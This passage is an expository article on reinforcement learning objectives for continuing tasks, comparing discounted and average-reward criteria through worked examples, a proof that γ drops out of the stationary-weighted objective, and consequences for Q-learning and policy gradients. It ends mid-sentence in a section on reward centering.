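# Discounting and the objective of a reinforcement learner in continuing problems, with and without ergodicity

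## What can an agent maximise when its task never ends?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent makes a sequence of decisions and learns from their consequences. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the situation and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, which is higher for better outcomes, and enters a new situation. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time.

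The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and two rules. One rule gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The other gives the expected reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that both depend only on the current state and action. The sets are finite unless stated otherwise.

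A policy, written π, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. A stationary policy uses the same probabilities at every step. In finite problems, we lose little by considering only stationary policies, because they include optimal policies for the usual expected-reward criteria, as *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) notes. Once we fix a stationary policy, the states follow a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities.

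Some tasks break into episodes. When a game of chess ends, the board resets, and a blunder in one game does no harm in the next. A continuing problem has no resets. In *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, Naik (2024) gives the example of a rover on Mars that hits a rock, damages a sensor and has to use the damaged sensor on every later trip. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) give more ordinary examples: routing internet packets, controlling the temperature of a data centre and managing the stock of a warehouse.

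A simplified version of the warehouse has two states, full and bare. On a full day the agent can sell steadily, which earns 1.6 and leaves the warehouse full the next morning, or clear the shelves, which earns 3 and leaves it bare. On a bare day the agent has nothing to sell, so it earns 0 and restocks, and the warehouse is full the next day. If the warehouse starts full, the steady policy earns 1.6 every day, while the clear-out policy alternates between 3 and 0.

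Adding up the rewards can rank the two policies over any fixed, long stretch. After 1,000 days, the steady policy has earned 1,600 and the clear-out policy 1,500. But when the task never ends, both sums grow without limit, and neither infinite total is larger than the other. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, treat such a total as nonexistent, so it cannot rank one policy against another. A total can also fail to exist when the running sum stays bounded. For example, rewards that keep alternating between +1 and −1 give running totals that alternate between 1 and 0 and never settle on a value.

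### Two ways to get a finite score

One repair is to shrink later rewards. Pick a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. The discounted value of a state s under a policy π is then the expected sum

vπ(s) = E( R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + … ), starting in s and following π,

where R₁ is the reward for the first action. If every reward is 1, the sum comes to 1/(1−γ). If no reward is larger in size than some number M, the discounted value can never be larger in size than M/(1−γ), so the infinity is gone.

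In some problems γ describes a real feature of the situation. Money now is worth more than money later, and a discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, about 1% when γ is 0.99. γ can also describe the chance that a task continues. Suppose a business has a chance of 1−γ of closing for good after each day. The chance that it is still open t days from now is γ to the power t, so the expected undiscounted total up to the closure equals the discounted value, and the expected life of the business is 1/(1−γ) days. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that this reading assumes the risk of stopping is the same whatever the agent does, and often it isn't. The dispute about discounting is mostly about problems with no interest rate and no random stop, where the designer adds the discount factor to keep the sum finite.

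The quantity 1/(1−γ) also serves as a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks, and its usual name is the effective horizon.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Steps until the weight has halved | Weight on a reward 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 | 0.90 |

A reward at the horizon still has a weight of about 0.35 to 0.37, and rewards beyond it carry a little over a third of the total weight. But the differences between the rows are large. With γ at 0.9 and one step per day, what happens to the warehouse next season has practically no effect on the score.

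The other repair is to divide by time. The average reward of a policy is the long-run expected reward per step,

gπ(s) = limit, as n grows, of (1/n) · E( R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ ), starting in s and following π.

Dewanto and Gallagher trace this criterion to Ronald Howard's work in 1960. The limit is finite for every stationary policy in a finite problem. In the warehouse, the steady policy scores 1.6 and the clear-out policy scores 1.5, which agrees with the count after 1,000 days.

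No finite stretch of rewards affects the average reward, because its sum is divided by a number of steps, n, that grows without limit. A policy that earns nothing for ten years and 1.6 a day after that has an average reward of 1.6, the same as one that earns 1.6 a day from the start. Discounting would distinguish the two policies because it gives the most weight to early rewards and progressively less to later ones.

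### Where a policy spends its time

To compare the two scores properly, we need to know how often an agent visits each state in the long run. In a slightly less predictable version of the warehouse, under some policy, a full warehouse is still full the next day with probability 0.9, and a bare one gets its delivery and becomes full with probability 0.5. If the chance of finding it full today is 5/6, tomorrow's chance is 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5, which is again 5/6. A distribution over states that a policy leaves unchanged from one step to the next is called a stationary distribution, written dπ. It also gives the fraction of time the agent spends in each state, here five days in six full and one in six bare. If a full day earns 1.8 on average and a bare day earns nothing, the average reward is 5/6 × 1.8, or 1.5. In general, when there is only one stationary distribution, the average reward is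 the sum over states of the expected reward in each state, weighted by dπ.

Some states don't matter in the long run. Suppose the original warehouse also has an opening-day state, which leads to full and which no state leads back to. The agent passes through it only once. A state that the agent visits only finitely many times is called transient, and a stationary distribution gives it zero weight. Whether a state is transient can depend on the policy. If the agent sells steadily, the bare state is also transient, because an agent that starts there restocks once and never returns to it.

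The remaining states form recurrent classes. Once the agent enters a recurrent class, it never leaves and keeps revisiting every state in it. The only recurrent class contains just the full state under the steady policy, and both the full and bare states under the clear-out policy.

The clear-out policy adds a complication because it alternates strictly between full and bare. An agent that starts full returns to full only after an even number of days. Such a chain is periodic, here with period 2; a ring of three states that the agent walks round in order has period 3. The policy's stationary distribution is half full and half bare, which correctly describes how the agent divides its time. But the probability of being full on a given distant day never settles at one half, because it is 1 on even days and 0 on odd days. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ergodicity in reinforcement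 learning* that one action with some chance of leaving the agent where it is will typically make the chain aperiodic. In the warehouse, an occasional late delivery would have this effect.

In this warehouse, every stationary policy produces exactly one recurrent class. In the rest of this discussion, an ergodic problem is a finite Markov decision process with this property. Its long-run behaviour depends on the policy and not on the starting state, so even a bad first decade doesn't affect the long-run average.

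If the agent can also choose on full days to close the warehouse permanently, the problem gains a closed state that earns 0 and has no exit. The steady policy then has two recurrent classes, full and closed, and its average reward is 1.6 if the agent starts in full and 0 if it starts in closed. A problem is multichain if some policy has two or more recurrent classes. Naik gives a starker example with two separate loops of states, where the same policy earns +1 per step for ever if the agent starts in the left loop and −1 per step for ever if it starts in the right.

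In a multichain problem, what happens in the long run can depend on where the agent starts, on luck or on an early choice. The stationary distribution is also no longer unique. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) cites the standard theorem that a chain has exactly one stationary distribution if and only if it has a single recurrent class. In the warehouse that can close, "certainly full", "certainly closed" and every mixture of the two are stationary under the steady policy. Learning is also harder because the agent may never visit some states that matter in its single life, a difficulty that *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* also raises.

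A problem can be multichain even if every mistake can be undone. Suppose an agent runs one of two sites and can move to the other on any day. The policy of never moving has two recurrent classes, one per site, so the problem is multichain. Yet no mistake is permanent, and the best achievable average reward is the same from both sites. Dewanto and Gallagher use the established term "communicating" for problems in which, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. A problem with permanent closure is not communicating, because no policy leads back from closure.

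Papers define "ergodic" differently. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses it only for problems where, under every stationary policy, the agent can get from any state to any other and the chain is aperiodic. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) allows periodic chains but not transient states. The two-state warehouse fails the first definition because clearing the shelves gives a periodic chain, and the second because selling steadily makes the bare state transient. It is ergodic in the sense used here, which allows both and which much of the literature calls "unichain". Baumann and colleagues also apply the word to rewards instead of states, when the average over one endless run equals the average over many parallel runs. That is a separate property, and it has a separate name below.

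### Which states the score should count

In an ergodic problem, average reward gives each policy a single number, while discounted value gives it a separate number for each state. A policy can do well from some states and badly from others.

The usual definition of an optimal policy under discounting avoids this problem by requiring the policy to have the highest discounted value in every state. Some policy always meets this requirement if the agent can store a separate choice of action for each state. Large problems have far too many states for that, so the agent has to use a compact formula that treats many states alike and cannot represent many policies, usually including the optimal one. Among the policies it can represent, one may be better in some states and another better in others. As Naik and colleagues stress, the definition does not rank two such policies. Ranking them requires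 a decision about how much weight to give each state.

There are two main candidates. The start-state objective takes the discounted value where the agent begins. If μ(s) is the probability of beginning in state s, then

start-state objective = Σₛ μ(s) · vπ(s).

The stationary-weighted objective averages the discounted values over the states the agent visits in the long run:

stationary-weighted objective = Σₛ dπ(s) · vπ(s).

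The formulas differ only in how they weight the values, and people who argue about discounting sometimes have different formulas in mind. The starting distribution μ is part of the problem and is the same for every policy, but the stationary distribution dπ depends on the policy, so when dπ supplies the weights, changing the policy changes both the values and the weights.

The warehouse shows how much this can matter. Let it start full, and compute both objectives for both policies at two discount factors.

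| Objective | Policy | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-state | Steady | 8.00 | 16.00 |
| Start-state | Clear-out | 8.33 | 15.79 |
| Stationary-weighted | Steady | 8.00 | 16.00 |
| Stationary-weighted | Clear-out | 7.50 | 15.00 |

Under the start-state objective, the better policy depends on γ. It is clearing the shelves at 0.8 and selling steadily at 0.9, with the switch at 0.875. A lower γ favours clearing the shelves because it puts less weight on the empty day that follows the reward of 3.

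Under the stationary-weighted objective, the steady policy scores higher at both discount factors. This is true at 0.8 even though the clear-out policy has the higher discounted value from both a full warehouse (8.33 against 8.00) and a bare one (6.67 against 6.40). This happens because an agent that keeps clearing the shelves spends half its days in the bare state, where the values are low, while an agent that sells steadily is never there.

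Naik and colleagues think the start-state objective is a poor fit for continuing problems, because it puts great weight on the early part of an endless task and the agent may never return to the states it started from. This objection is fair when γ is only a device to keep a sum finite. It is weaker when the discount is real, since an owner who pays interest and has to choose a policy today has good reason to ask what that policy is worth from today on. The stationary-weighted objective has its own difficulty. It takes its weights from a stationary distribution, and a multichain problem may have infinitely many.

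The two-state warehouse example shows that the discount factor γ can change which policy is best under the start-state objective, even in an ergodic problem. Under the stationary-weighted objective, which averages discounted values over the states an agent visits in the long run, the best policy in this example is the same at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9. Two values of γ in such a small example prove very little, and the pattern might be an accident of the numbers. It remains open whether γ can ever change which policy is best under this second objective.

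## Why does the discount factor drop out of the objective in an ergodic problem?

The agreement between the two discount factors in the warehouse was no accident. In an ergodic problem, every stationary policy π satisfies

Σₛ dπ(s) · vπ(s) = gπ / (1−γ)

for every discount factor γ. The left side is the stationary-weighted objective. On the right, gπ is the average reward, which involves no discounting at all. Since 1/(1−γ) is the same positive number for every policy, it stretches all the scores equally and cannot change their order. In the warehouse, the steady policy's scores of 8.00 and 16.00 are 1.6 divided by 0.2 and by 0.1. The clear-out policy's 7.50 and 15.00 are 1.5 divided by the same two numbers.

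### A chain with two states

A smaller example shows what happens to the effect of discounting. Under one fixed policy, an agent moves between state A, where the reward is 1, and state B, where the reward is 0. At each step, it moves from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays where it is. In the long run, it moves from A to B as often as from B to A, so it spends three times as long in A as in B. The stationary distribution is therefore d = (0.75, 0.25), and the average reward is 0.75.

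The expected reward on each step depends on where the agent begins:

| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.804 | 0.753 |
| In B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.588 | 0.742 |
| At random, with probabilities d | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An agent that starts in A has its best expected rewards early, so A looks especially good when γ is low. An agent that starts in B has its worst expected rewards early. But if the starting state is drawn from d, the expected reward is 0.75 on every step. Discounting moves weight from later steps to earlier ones, which makes no difference when all steps have the same expected reward. The expected discounted sum is then 0.75/(1−γ).

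The stationary-weighted objective averages the states' discounted values using the stationary distribution d as weights. This average equals the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent whose starting state is drawn from d.

The discounted values lead to the same answer. They solve the equations v(A) = 1 + γ(0.9·v(A) + 0.1·v(B)) and v(B) = γ(0.3·v(A) + 0.7·v(B)).

| γ | v(A) | v(B) | 0.75·v(A) + 0.25·v(B) | Multiplied by 1−γ |
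|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.43 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 8.04 | 5.87 | 7.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 75.62 | 73.15 | 75.00 | 0.75 |

Raising the discount factor from γ = 0.5 to γ = 0.9 increases the gap between the two states' values from 1.43 to 2.17. At γ = 0.9, A's value is 0.54 above the average of 7.50 and B's is 1.63 below it. The agent is in A three times as often as in B, so the two deviations cancel. In the guest lecture *Demystifying Discounting*, Naik (2024) calls such deviations centred discounted values, because subtracting the average reward from every reward before discounting also produces them. The identity is equivalent to saying that the centred values average to zero under d for every γ.

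### The proof

Under the policy, the agent moves from s to s′ in one step with probability P(s, s′), and is in s′ t steps after being in s with probability Pᵗ(s, s′). The expected reward for a step taken from s is r(s), and the policy's stationary distribution, discounted value and average reward are d, v and g.

1. Expand the discounted value as a sum over time. The reward t steps ahead depends on where the agent is by then, so v(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ′ Pᵗ(s, s′) · r(s′), with t running over 0, 1, 2 and so on.

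2. Multiply by d(s), add over all starting states s and regroup the terms: Σₛ d(s) · v(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ′ [ Σₛ d(s) · Pᵗ(s, s′) ] · r(s′). The regrouping is safe because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.

3. The square bracket is the probability of being in s′ after t steps when the start comes from d. Stationarity means that dP = d, so one step leaves d unchanged. A second step gives (dP)P = dP = d, and the same argument covers every later step. The bracket is therefore d(s′) for every t.

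4. What remains inside the sum over time is Σₛ′ d(s′) · r(s′), which is the average reward g. The whole expression is g · (1 + γ + γ² + …), and the geometric series sums to 1/(1−γ).

The result depends on the third step. Naik uses the same step in his thesis to prove a related fact about undiscounted problems, that the differential values of states average to zero under d. The differential value of a state is the expected sum of all future rewards after subtracting the average reward from each one.

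### From hidden states to function approximation

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a short proof, possibly the first in print. It uses a recursion instead of a sum over time. The value of a state is its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Averaging both sides with weights d turns the left side into the objective, J. On the right, the rewards average to g, and the next state's value averages to J because the next state also has distribution d. Hence J = g + γJ, so J = g/(1−γ).

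The paper was about agents whose sensors can't tell some states apart. Such an agent has to act the same way in all the states that produce the same observation. Singh and colleagues defined the value of an observation as the average value of those states, weighted by how often the agent is in each one in the long run. They then showed that there may be no policy that is best for every observation. In their example, the agent has only one decision to make, and choosing one of the actions more often raises the value of one observation but lowers the value of another.

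To rank policies anyway, they needed a single number, so they considered two ways of weighting the observations. The first used the probability of starting in each observation, which they thought gave the start too much importance in an endless problem. The second used the probability of occupying each observation, and they proved that this amounts to maximising average reward. The agent's poor sensors don't affect the result, because summing over observations, and within each observation over the states that produce it, is the same as summing over all the states.

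Later work moved the argument from sensors to function approximation, which uses a compact formula instead of a table with an entry for every state. Naik's lecture takes the identity from section 10.4 of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook. In their 2019 paper, Naik, Sutton and colleagues credit both the textbook and the 1994 paper. They face much the same difficulty as Singh and colleagues did, since there may be no policy available to the agent that is best in every state. The natural way to combine discounted values into a single score again gives the average reward.

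### What the proof requires

The algebra requires only that d is stationary, so it holds even if the state probabilities never converge over time. For example, the clear-out policy in the warehouse alternates strictly between full and bare, and at γ = 0.8 its values of 8.33 and 6.67 still average to 7.50. The algebra also holds when there is more than one recurrent class. Singh and colleagues assume that the problem is ergodic under every stationary policy, which ensures that each policy has only one stationary distribution and that g is the average reward from every starting state. Both can fail when some choices are irreversible.

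The discount factor drops out only if the starting state is drawn from the stationary distribution. Suppose the two-state agent always starts in A instead. Its discounted value multiplied by 1−γ is then 0.804 when γ is 0.9 and 0.929 when γ is 0.5, and neither equals the average reward of 0.75. Because the reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, these numbers are also the discounted share of time in A, which weights each time step by its discount, with the weights scaled to sum to 1. They exceed 0.75 because the early visits to A carry extra weight.

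*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the same tilt toward the starting state in an engine-replacement problem. Under the best policy, the machine is in its good state 66.7% of the time in the long run, but the discounted share is 69.0% when the machine starts in that state. The gap closes only as γ approaches 1. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that, in ergodic problems, the discounted value multiplied by 1−γ tends to the average reward in this limit, whatever the starting state. If the starting state is drawn from the stationary distribution, the two are equal at every γ.

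Conversely, if the discounted share of time in each state matches the starting distribution, that distribution must be stationary. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) proves this for models of very large populations in which each agent responds to the distribution of all the others. Let μ be the starting distribution and ν the discounted share of time in each state. The start accounts for a fraction 1−γ of the total weight, and every other visit comes one step after an earlier one, so ν = (1−γ)μ + γνP. If ν = μ, then for any γ above 0 this equation reduces to μ = μP, which means that μ is stationary.

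### Other ways of discounting

Nothing in the proof depends on the weights being powers of γ. Let the reward t steps ahead have any fixed weight wₜ, and suppose the weights add up to a finite total W. The first three steps go through unchanged, and the last one gives

stationary-weighted objective = W · gπ.

Naik and colleagues point out that the average reward therefore determines the ranking under any such weighting scheme. For example, counting only the next two rewards gives each a weight of 1 and all later rewards a weight of 0. In the two-state chain, the two-step total is 1.9 from A and 0.3 from B. Weighted by d, these average to 1.5, which is twice the average reward of 0.75.

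The result does not cover hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest form, hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps ahead the weight 1/(1+t), so the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, reaching about 7.5 after 1,000 steps and 14.4 after a million. With a stationary start and an average reward of 0.75, the expected discounted total is 0.75 times this sum, so it also grows without limit, as it does for every policy with a positive average reward. The weights therefore have no finite sum W to divide by, and the total is infinite, which discounting was supposed to prevent.

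The identity holds for slowly decaying weights as long as their sum is finite. Weights of 1/(1+t)² eventually decay more slowly than γ^t for any discount factor γ < 1, but they add up to about 1.64, so the identity holds for them. It also holds for hyperbolic weights if the sum stops after a fixed number of steps, which fits the view of Naik and colleagues that hyperbolic discounting belongs in problems with a finite horizon.

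The weights must also not depend on the state. Suppose γ is the chance that the warehouse survives another day, and closure is more likely on bare days. A policy that often leaves the warehouse bare then has a smaller total weight W on its future than one that keeps it full, and this difference could change how the policies rank.

### Weights that move with the policy

The objective still accounts for the future when γ is 0, even though the value of a state is then just its immediate reward. It averages these values over the states a policy visits in the long run, and it ranks policies the same way as at 0.99. In the warehouse, clearing the shelves earns 3 on a full day and selling steadily earns 1.6. Comparing only full days would favour clearing them, but the objective also includes the days after the shelves are cleared.

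The clear-out policy scores (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, below the steady policy's 1.6, because half the weight of its long-run state distribution, dπ, falls on bare days. A policy's long-run consequences enter the objective through dπ, whether or not they also enter through the discounted values.

Fixing the weights breaks the result. Suppose we give full and bare half the weight each for both policies:

| Weights on full and bare | Policy | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 |
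|---|---|---|---|
| Half each, for both policies | Steady | 7.20 | 15.20 |
| Half each, for both policies | Clear-out | 7.50 | 15.00 |
| Each policy's own dπ | Steady | 8.00 | 16.00 |
| Each policy's own dπ | Clear-out | 7.50 | 15.00 |

The better policy changes between the two discount factors if the weights are fixed, but not if each policy has its own weights. Singh and colleagues had already noticed that changing the policy changes the weights as well as the values, so it can trade a loss in one place for a gain in another.

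Naik and colleagues describe a fixed weighting as a different problem, with the same transitions but a new starting distribution. The agent also has to be given the weights because it cannot learn them from experience, whereas dπ comes from its own behaviour. Naik and colleagues accept that a fixed weighting could be useful in some applications, but they consider it an extension of the usual framework.

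### What follows for policies and for algorithms

In an ergodic problem, one policy beats another under the stationary-weighted objective if and only if it has the higher average reward. This is true for every γ and for any set of stationary policies, including the limited set that a compact formula can represent. Changing γ changes the margin but not the ranking. The steady policy leads by 0.5 at γ = 0.8 and by 1.0 at γ = 0.9.

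Naik and colleagues conclude that, under this objective, γ is a setting of the learning algorithm and not part of the problem. An algorithm could in principle estimate discounted values, average them over the states the policy visits, and adjust the policy to raise that average. Its designer could choose any convenient γ, since the target would be the same.

The identity doesn't establish that this is the right objective. When the discount is real, as it is for an owner who pays interest, there is still a case for the start-state objective, and the best policy under that objective depends on γ.

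It also doesn't follow that discounted algorithms maximise average reward, an inference Naik and colleagues specifically warn against. Common methods such as Q-learning and Sarsa estimate the discounted value of each action in the current state and mostly take the action with the highest estimate, which is not the same as maximising an average weighted by dπ. At γ = 0.8, a warehouse agent that always took the action with the highest true discounted value would clear the shelves every time they were full and earn 1.5 a day, although it could earn 1.6.

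## If the objective is unchanged, why does the discount factor still change what agents learn?

In an ergodic problem, γ cannot change how the stationary-weighted objective ranks policies, but it can change how the actions in a single state rank by discounted value. Algorithms such as Q-learning and Sarsa use this ranking of actions to choose what to do.

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the agent takes action A in state S, receives reward R and arrives in state S′. The algorithm computes the temporal-difference error

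δ = R + γ · max Q(S′, a′) − Q(S, A),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in S′. It then moves Q(S, A) by a small fraction of δ. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. Under both algorithms, the agent mostly takes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimate. Neither algorithm estimates how often a policy visits each state, so neither takes into account that a change of policy also changes the weights dπ.

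### A choice between two loops

Naik and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a problem that has only one decision. In state 0, the agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a delayed reward of 2. Both paths lead back to state 0. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2020) uses the same problem and gives the average rewards as 0.2 for left and 0.4 for right, so each loop takes five steps. The reward of 2 comes on the fifth step, so its discounted weight from state 0 is γ⁴.

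An agent that always goes left collects 1 every five steps, starting immediately, so its discounted value at state 0 is 1/(1−γ⁵). If it always goes right, the value is 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵). Going right is better when 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, so when γ is above 2^(−1/4), or about 0.84.

| | Policy | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value at state 0 | Left | 1.03 | 1.49 | 2.44 |
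| Discounted value at state 0 | Right | 0.13 | 1.22 | 3.20 |
| Stationary-weighted objective | Left | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Stationary-weighted objective | Right | 0.80 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The stationary-weighted objective averages values over all five states on each loop, and it is twice as high for right as for left at every γ. The greedy choice compares values only at state 0, where left is still better at γ = 0.8 because state 0 has the highest value of any state on the left loop and the lowest on the right loop. The other four states have values between 0.61 and 1.19 on the left loop, where the agent has already collected its reward, and between 1.52 and 2.97 on the right loop, where it is getting closer to one.

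At γ = 0.8, a Q-learning agent goes left and earns half the reward it could even when its estimates are perfect, so more data would not help. Naik and colleagues conclude that, for greedy algorithms, the discount factor changes the problem the agent solves.

### Better in some states and worse in others

The title of their paper makes a stronger claim, that discounted reinforcement learning "is not an optimization problem". An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and a single number that measures how good each one is. The usual discounted criterion gives only a partial order, because it leaves two policies unranked when each is better than the other in some states.

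The gaps in the ranking cause no problems when the agent can store a separate choice for each state. Some policy is then best in every state, a result Naik and colleagues trace to a 1959 proof by Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. The agent can reach that policy without comparing two unranked policies. In his lecture, Naik cites the policy improvement theorem, which guarantees that switching to greedy actions never lowers the value of any state. Repeated improvements lead from any starting policy to the optimal one.

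Function approximation removes both guarantees. Suppose a help desk receives requests of two types, A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45, whatever the agent did before. Reply x solves type A, reply y solves type B, and each solved request earns 1. An agent that can tell the types apart solves everything. But if its compact formula treats the two types alike, it has to send the same reply to both. These are the discounted values at γ = 0.9:

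| Policy | Current request is A | Current request is B | Stationary-weighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 5.95 | 4.95 | 5.50 |
| Always y | 4.05 | 5.05 | 4.50 |

Neither policy is better in both states. Randomly mixing the two replies doesn't help, because sending x more often always raises the value at A and lowers it at B. This criterion therefore can't rank any two of the agent's policies, so it doesn't define a "best policy it can represent". The average reward does rank them, and always sending x is best, with 0.55 per request. When γ is above about 0.91, however, x is better in both states.

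### Does the start-state objective solve the problem?

An obvious reply is to choose the policy with the highest discounted value in the agent's starting state. This start-state objective gives every policy a number, so any two policies can be compared. If the help desk's first request is of type B, y ranks above x at γ = 0.9, by 5.05 to 4.95. A well-defined discounted optimisation problem therefore exists, and the paper's title is accurate only for the usual criterion. Naik and colleagues make this qualification in their abstract with the phrase "in its usual formulation".

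They reject this objective because a long-lived agent may spend its life in states nothing like the ones it started in. The help desk has a mild version of this problem. Reply y scores higher because solving the first request is worth 1, while x's advantage of 0.1 on every later request adds up to only 0.9 after discounting. Unless the discount reflects a real preference or interest rate, this is a poor reason to give the wrong reply to 55% of all later requests. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) similarly criticizes discounted solutions for being sensitive to the initial distribution.

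This argument is about which objective suits a continuing problem. It shows that for γ to affect the ranking of policies, someone has to choose weights that stay the same for every policy and then defend that choice. It doesn't show that discounting and optimisation are incompatible.

Choosing a start-state objective also doesn't make Q-learning or Sarsa maximise it. Their updates don't use the starting distribution, so under function approximation they may settle on a policy that is not the best available for that objective.

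### Policy gradients with a missing discount

Policy gradient methods look better suited to maximising a chosen objective, because they repeatedly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises it. For the start-state objective, the exact direction includes two discounts. The inner discount is part of each action's discounted value, and the outer discount multiplies the contribution of the decision at step t by γ^t.

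In a long task, the outer discount almost stops the agent from learning. With γ at 0.99, a decision at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004, so only the agent's early decisions noticeably affect its policy. Most implementations omit the outer discount.

Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. In their counterexample, the agent first continues with probability p₁ or stops. If it continues, it collects a reward of 1 with probability p₂. Each probability has its own parameter. The undiscounted score is p₁p₂ and the discounted score is γp₁p₂. Without the outer discount, the update to the first parameter is multiplied by γ, because the reward is one step away, but the update to the second is not.

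This mismatch rules out any underlying objective. For a smooth function of two parameters, the slope in the first parameter must change with the second at the same rate as the slope in the second changes with the first. Here, the two rates differ by a factor of γ.

Following such an update can also produce the worst possible policy under both the discounted and undiscounted objectives. In a second example, Nota and Thomas set γ to 0 and let one parameter control the choice between two actions in every state. The immediate reward is higher by 2 for the first action at the first decision, and higher by 4 for the second action at the next. The update adds these differences together and drives the policy towards the second action. But the first action is better under the discounted objective, which counts only the first reward, and also under the undiscounted total. The agent ends up scoring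 −1 and −99 on the two objectives when it could have scored 1 and 99.

The example is deliberately extreme, and both results concern episodic tasks, but they show that an update can use sensible discounted values throughout without maximising any objective. Nota and Thomas also reviewed the papers behind eight algorithms in a popular code library and found that only one acknowledged leaving out the outer discount. They revised their paper in October 2026 to correct some of the mathematics, and kept the main result.

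Kakade's *Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards* (2001) had already studied a discounted estimate of the gradient of average reward in continuing problems. It showed that this biased gradient is the exact gradient of a related discounted problem. This is consistent with Nota and Thomas's result because the related problem can change whenever the policy changes.

The stationary-weighted objective shows how. Its exact gradient has two parts:

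Σₛ dπ(s) · ∇vπ(s) + Σₛ ∇dπ(s) · vπ(s),

where ∇ means the rate of change as the parameters change. The first part changes the values and holds the weights fixed, while the second changes the weights. If the agent samples states as it meets them in the long run and leaves out the outer discount, its expected update is proportional to the first part alone. It is the exact gradient of a discounted problem whose starting distribution is fixed at the current dπ. After the policy changes, dπ changes too, so the next update belongs to a different problem.

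In the two-state warehouse, the missing part of the gradient is large enough to reverse the direction of learning. Let p be the probability of clearing the shelves on a full day. The average reward is (1.6 + 1.4p)/(1 + p), which falls as p rises, so the agent should always lower p. But at γ = 0.8 the first part of the gradient is positive at every p, so the agent learns to clear the shelves more often. At γ = 0.9 it is negative, and the agent learns to sell steadily. The sign changes at γ = 0.875, where the greedy choice also switches. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update without the outer discount as a biased approximation of the undiscounted objective, and in the warehouse this bias makes the agent learn the worse policy when γ is below 0.875.

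### Raising the discount factor

A larger γ reduces the conflict. Kakade also bounded the average reward of the policy found by solving the discounted problem. The bound depends on how γ compares with the mixing time, which is roughly how long the Markov chain runs before its state no longer depends much on where it started. If rewards settle to their long-run average well within the effective horizon, the discounted values already reflect most of what matters for average reward. The two loops behave similarly, although they are strictly periodic and so never technically mix. The greedy choice becomes right once the effective horizon reaches about 6.3 steps, slightly longer than one trip round a loop.

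Even when a designer knows a value of γ close enough to 1 for a given problem, learning tends to get harder as γ rises. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002), in *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, investigated whether this difficulty is inherent in discounting.

They compared two algorithms that estimate the values of states under a fixed policy as weighted sums of features, which are numbers that describe the state. The discounted algorithm normally includes a constant feature, equal to 1 in every state. The average-reward algorithm drops the constant feature and the discount, and subtracts a separate running estimate of the average reward from each reward.

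When γ is large, the constant feature needs a large weight. In the two-state chain from the proof, the discounted values at γ = 0.99 are 75.62 and 73.15. A weight that starts at 0 has to grow to about 75, although the agent needs only the difference of 2.47 to tell which state is better.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the two algorithms converge to the same estimates as γ approaches 1, apart from a constant added to every state's estimate. They also argued that the two behave similarly while learning if the constant feature has the right scale, which must grow with 1/(1−γ). They suggested that the advantages earlier experiments found for average-reward methods may have come from a badly scaled feature. This suggests that much of the trouble with a large γ comes from how algorithms represent values and can therefore be fixed. The analysis doesn't cover the choice of actions, so it doesn't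 count against the two-loop example, where a low γ gives the wrong answer even with perfect values.

### Subtracting the average reward

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, propose a repair that works with almost any discounted algorithm, which is to estimate the average reward and subtract it from every reward before learning. It relies on a decomposition that David Blackwell published in 1962. The discounted value of a state is the sum of three terms:

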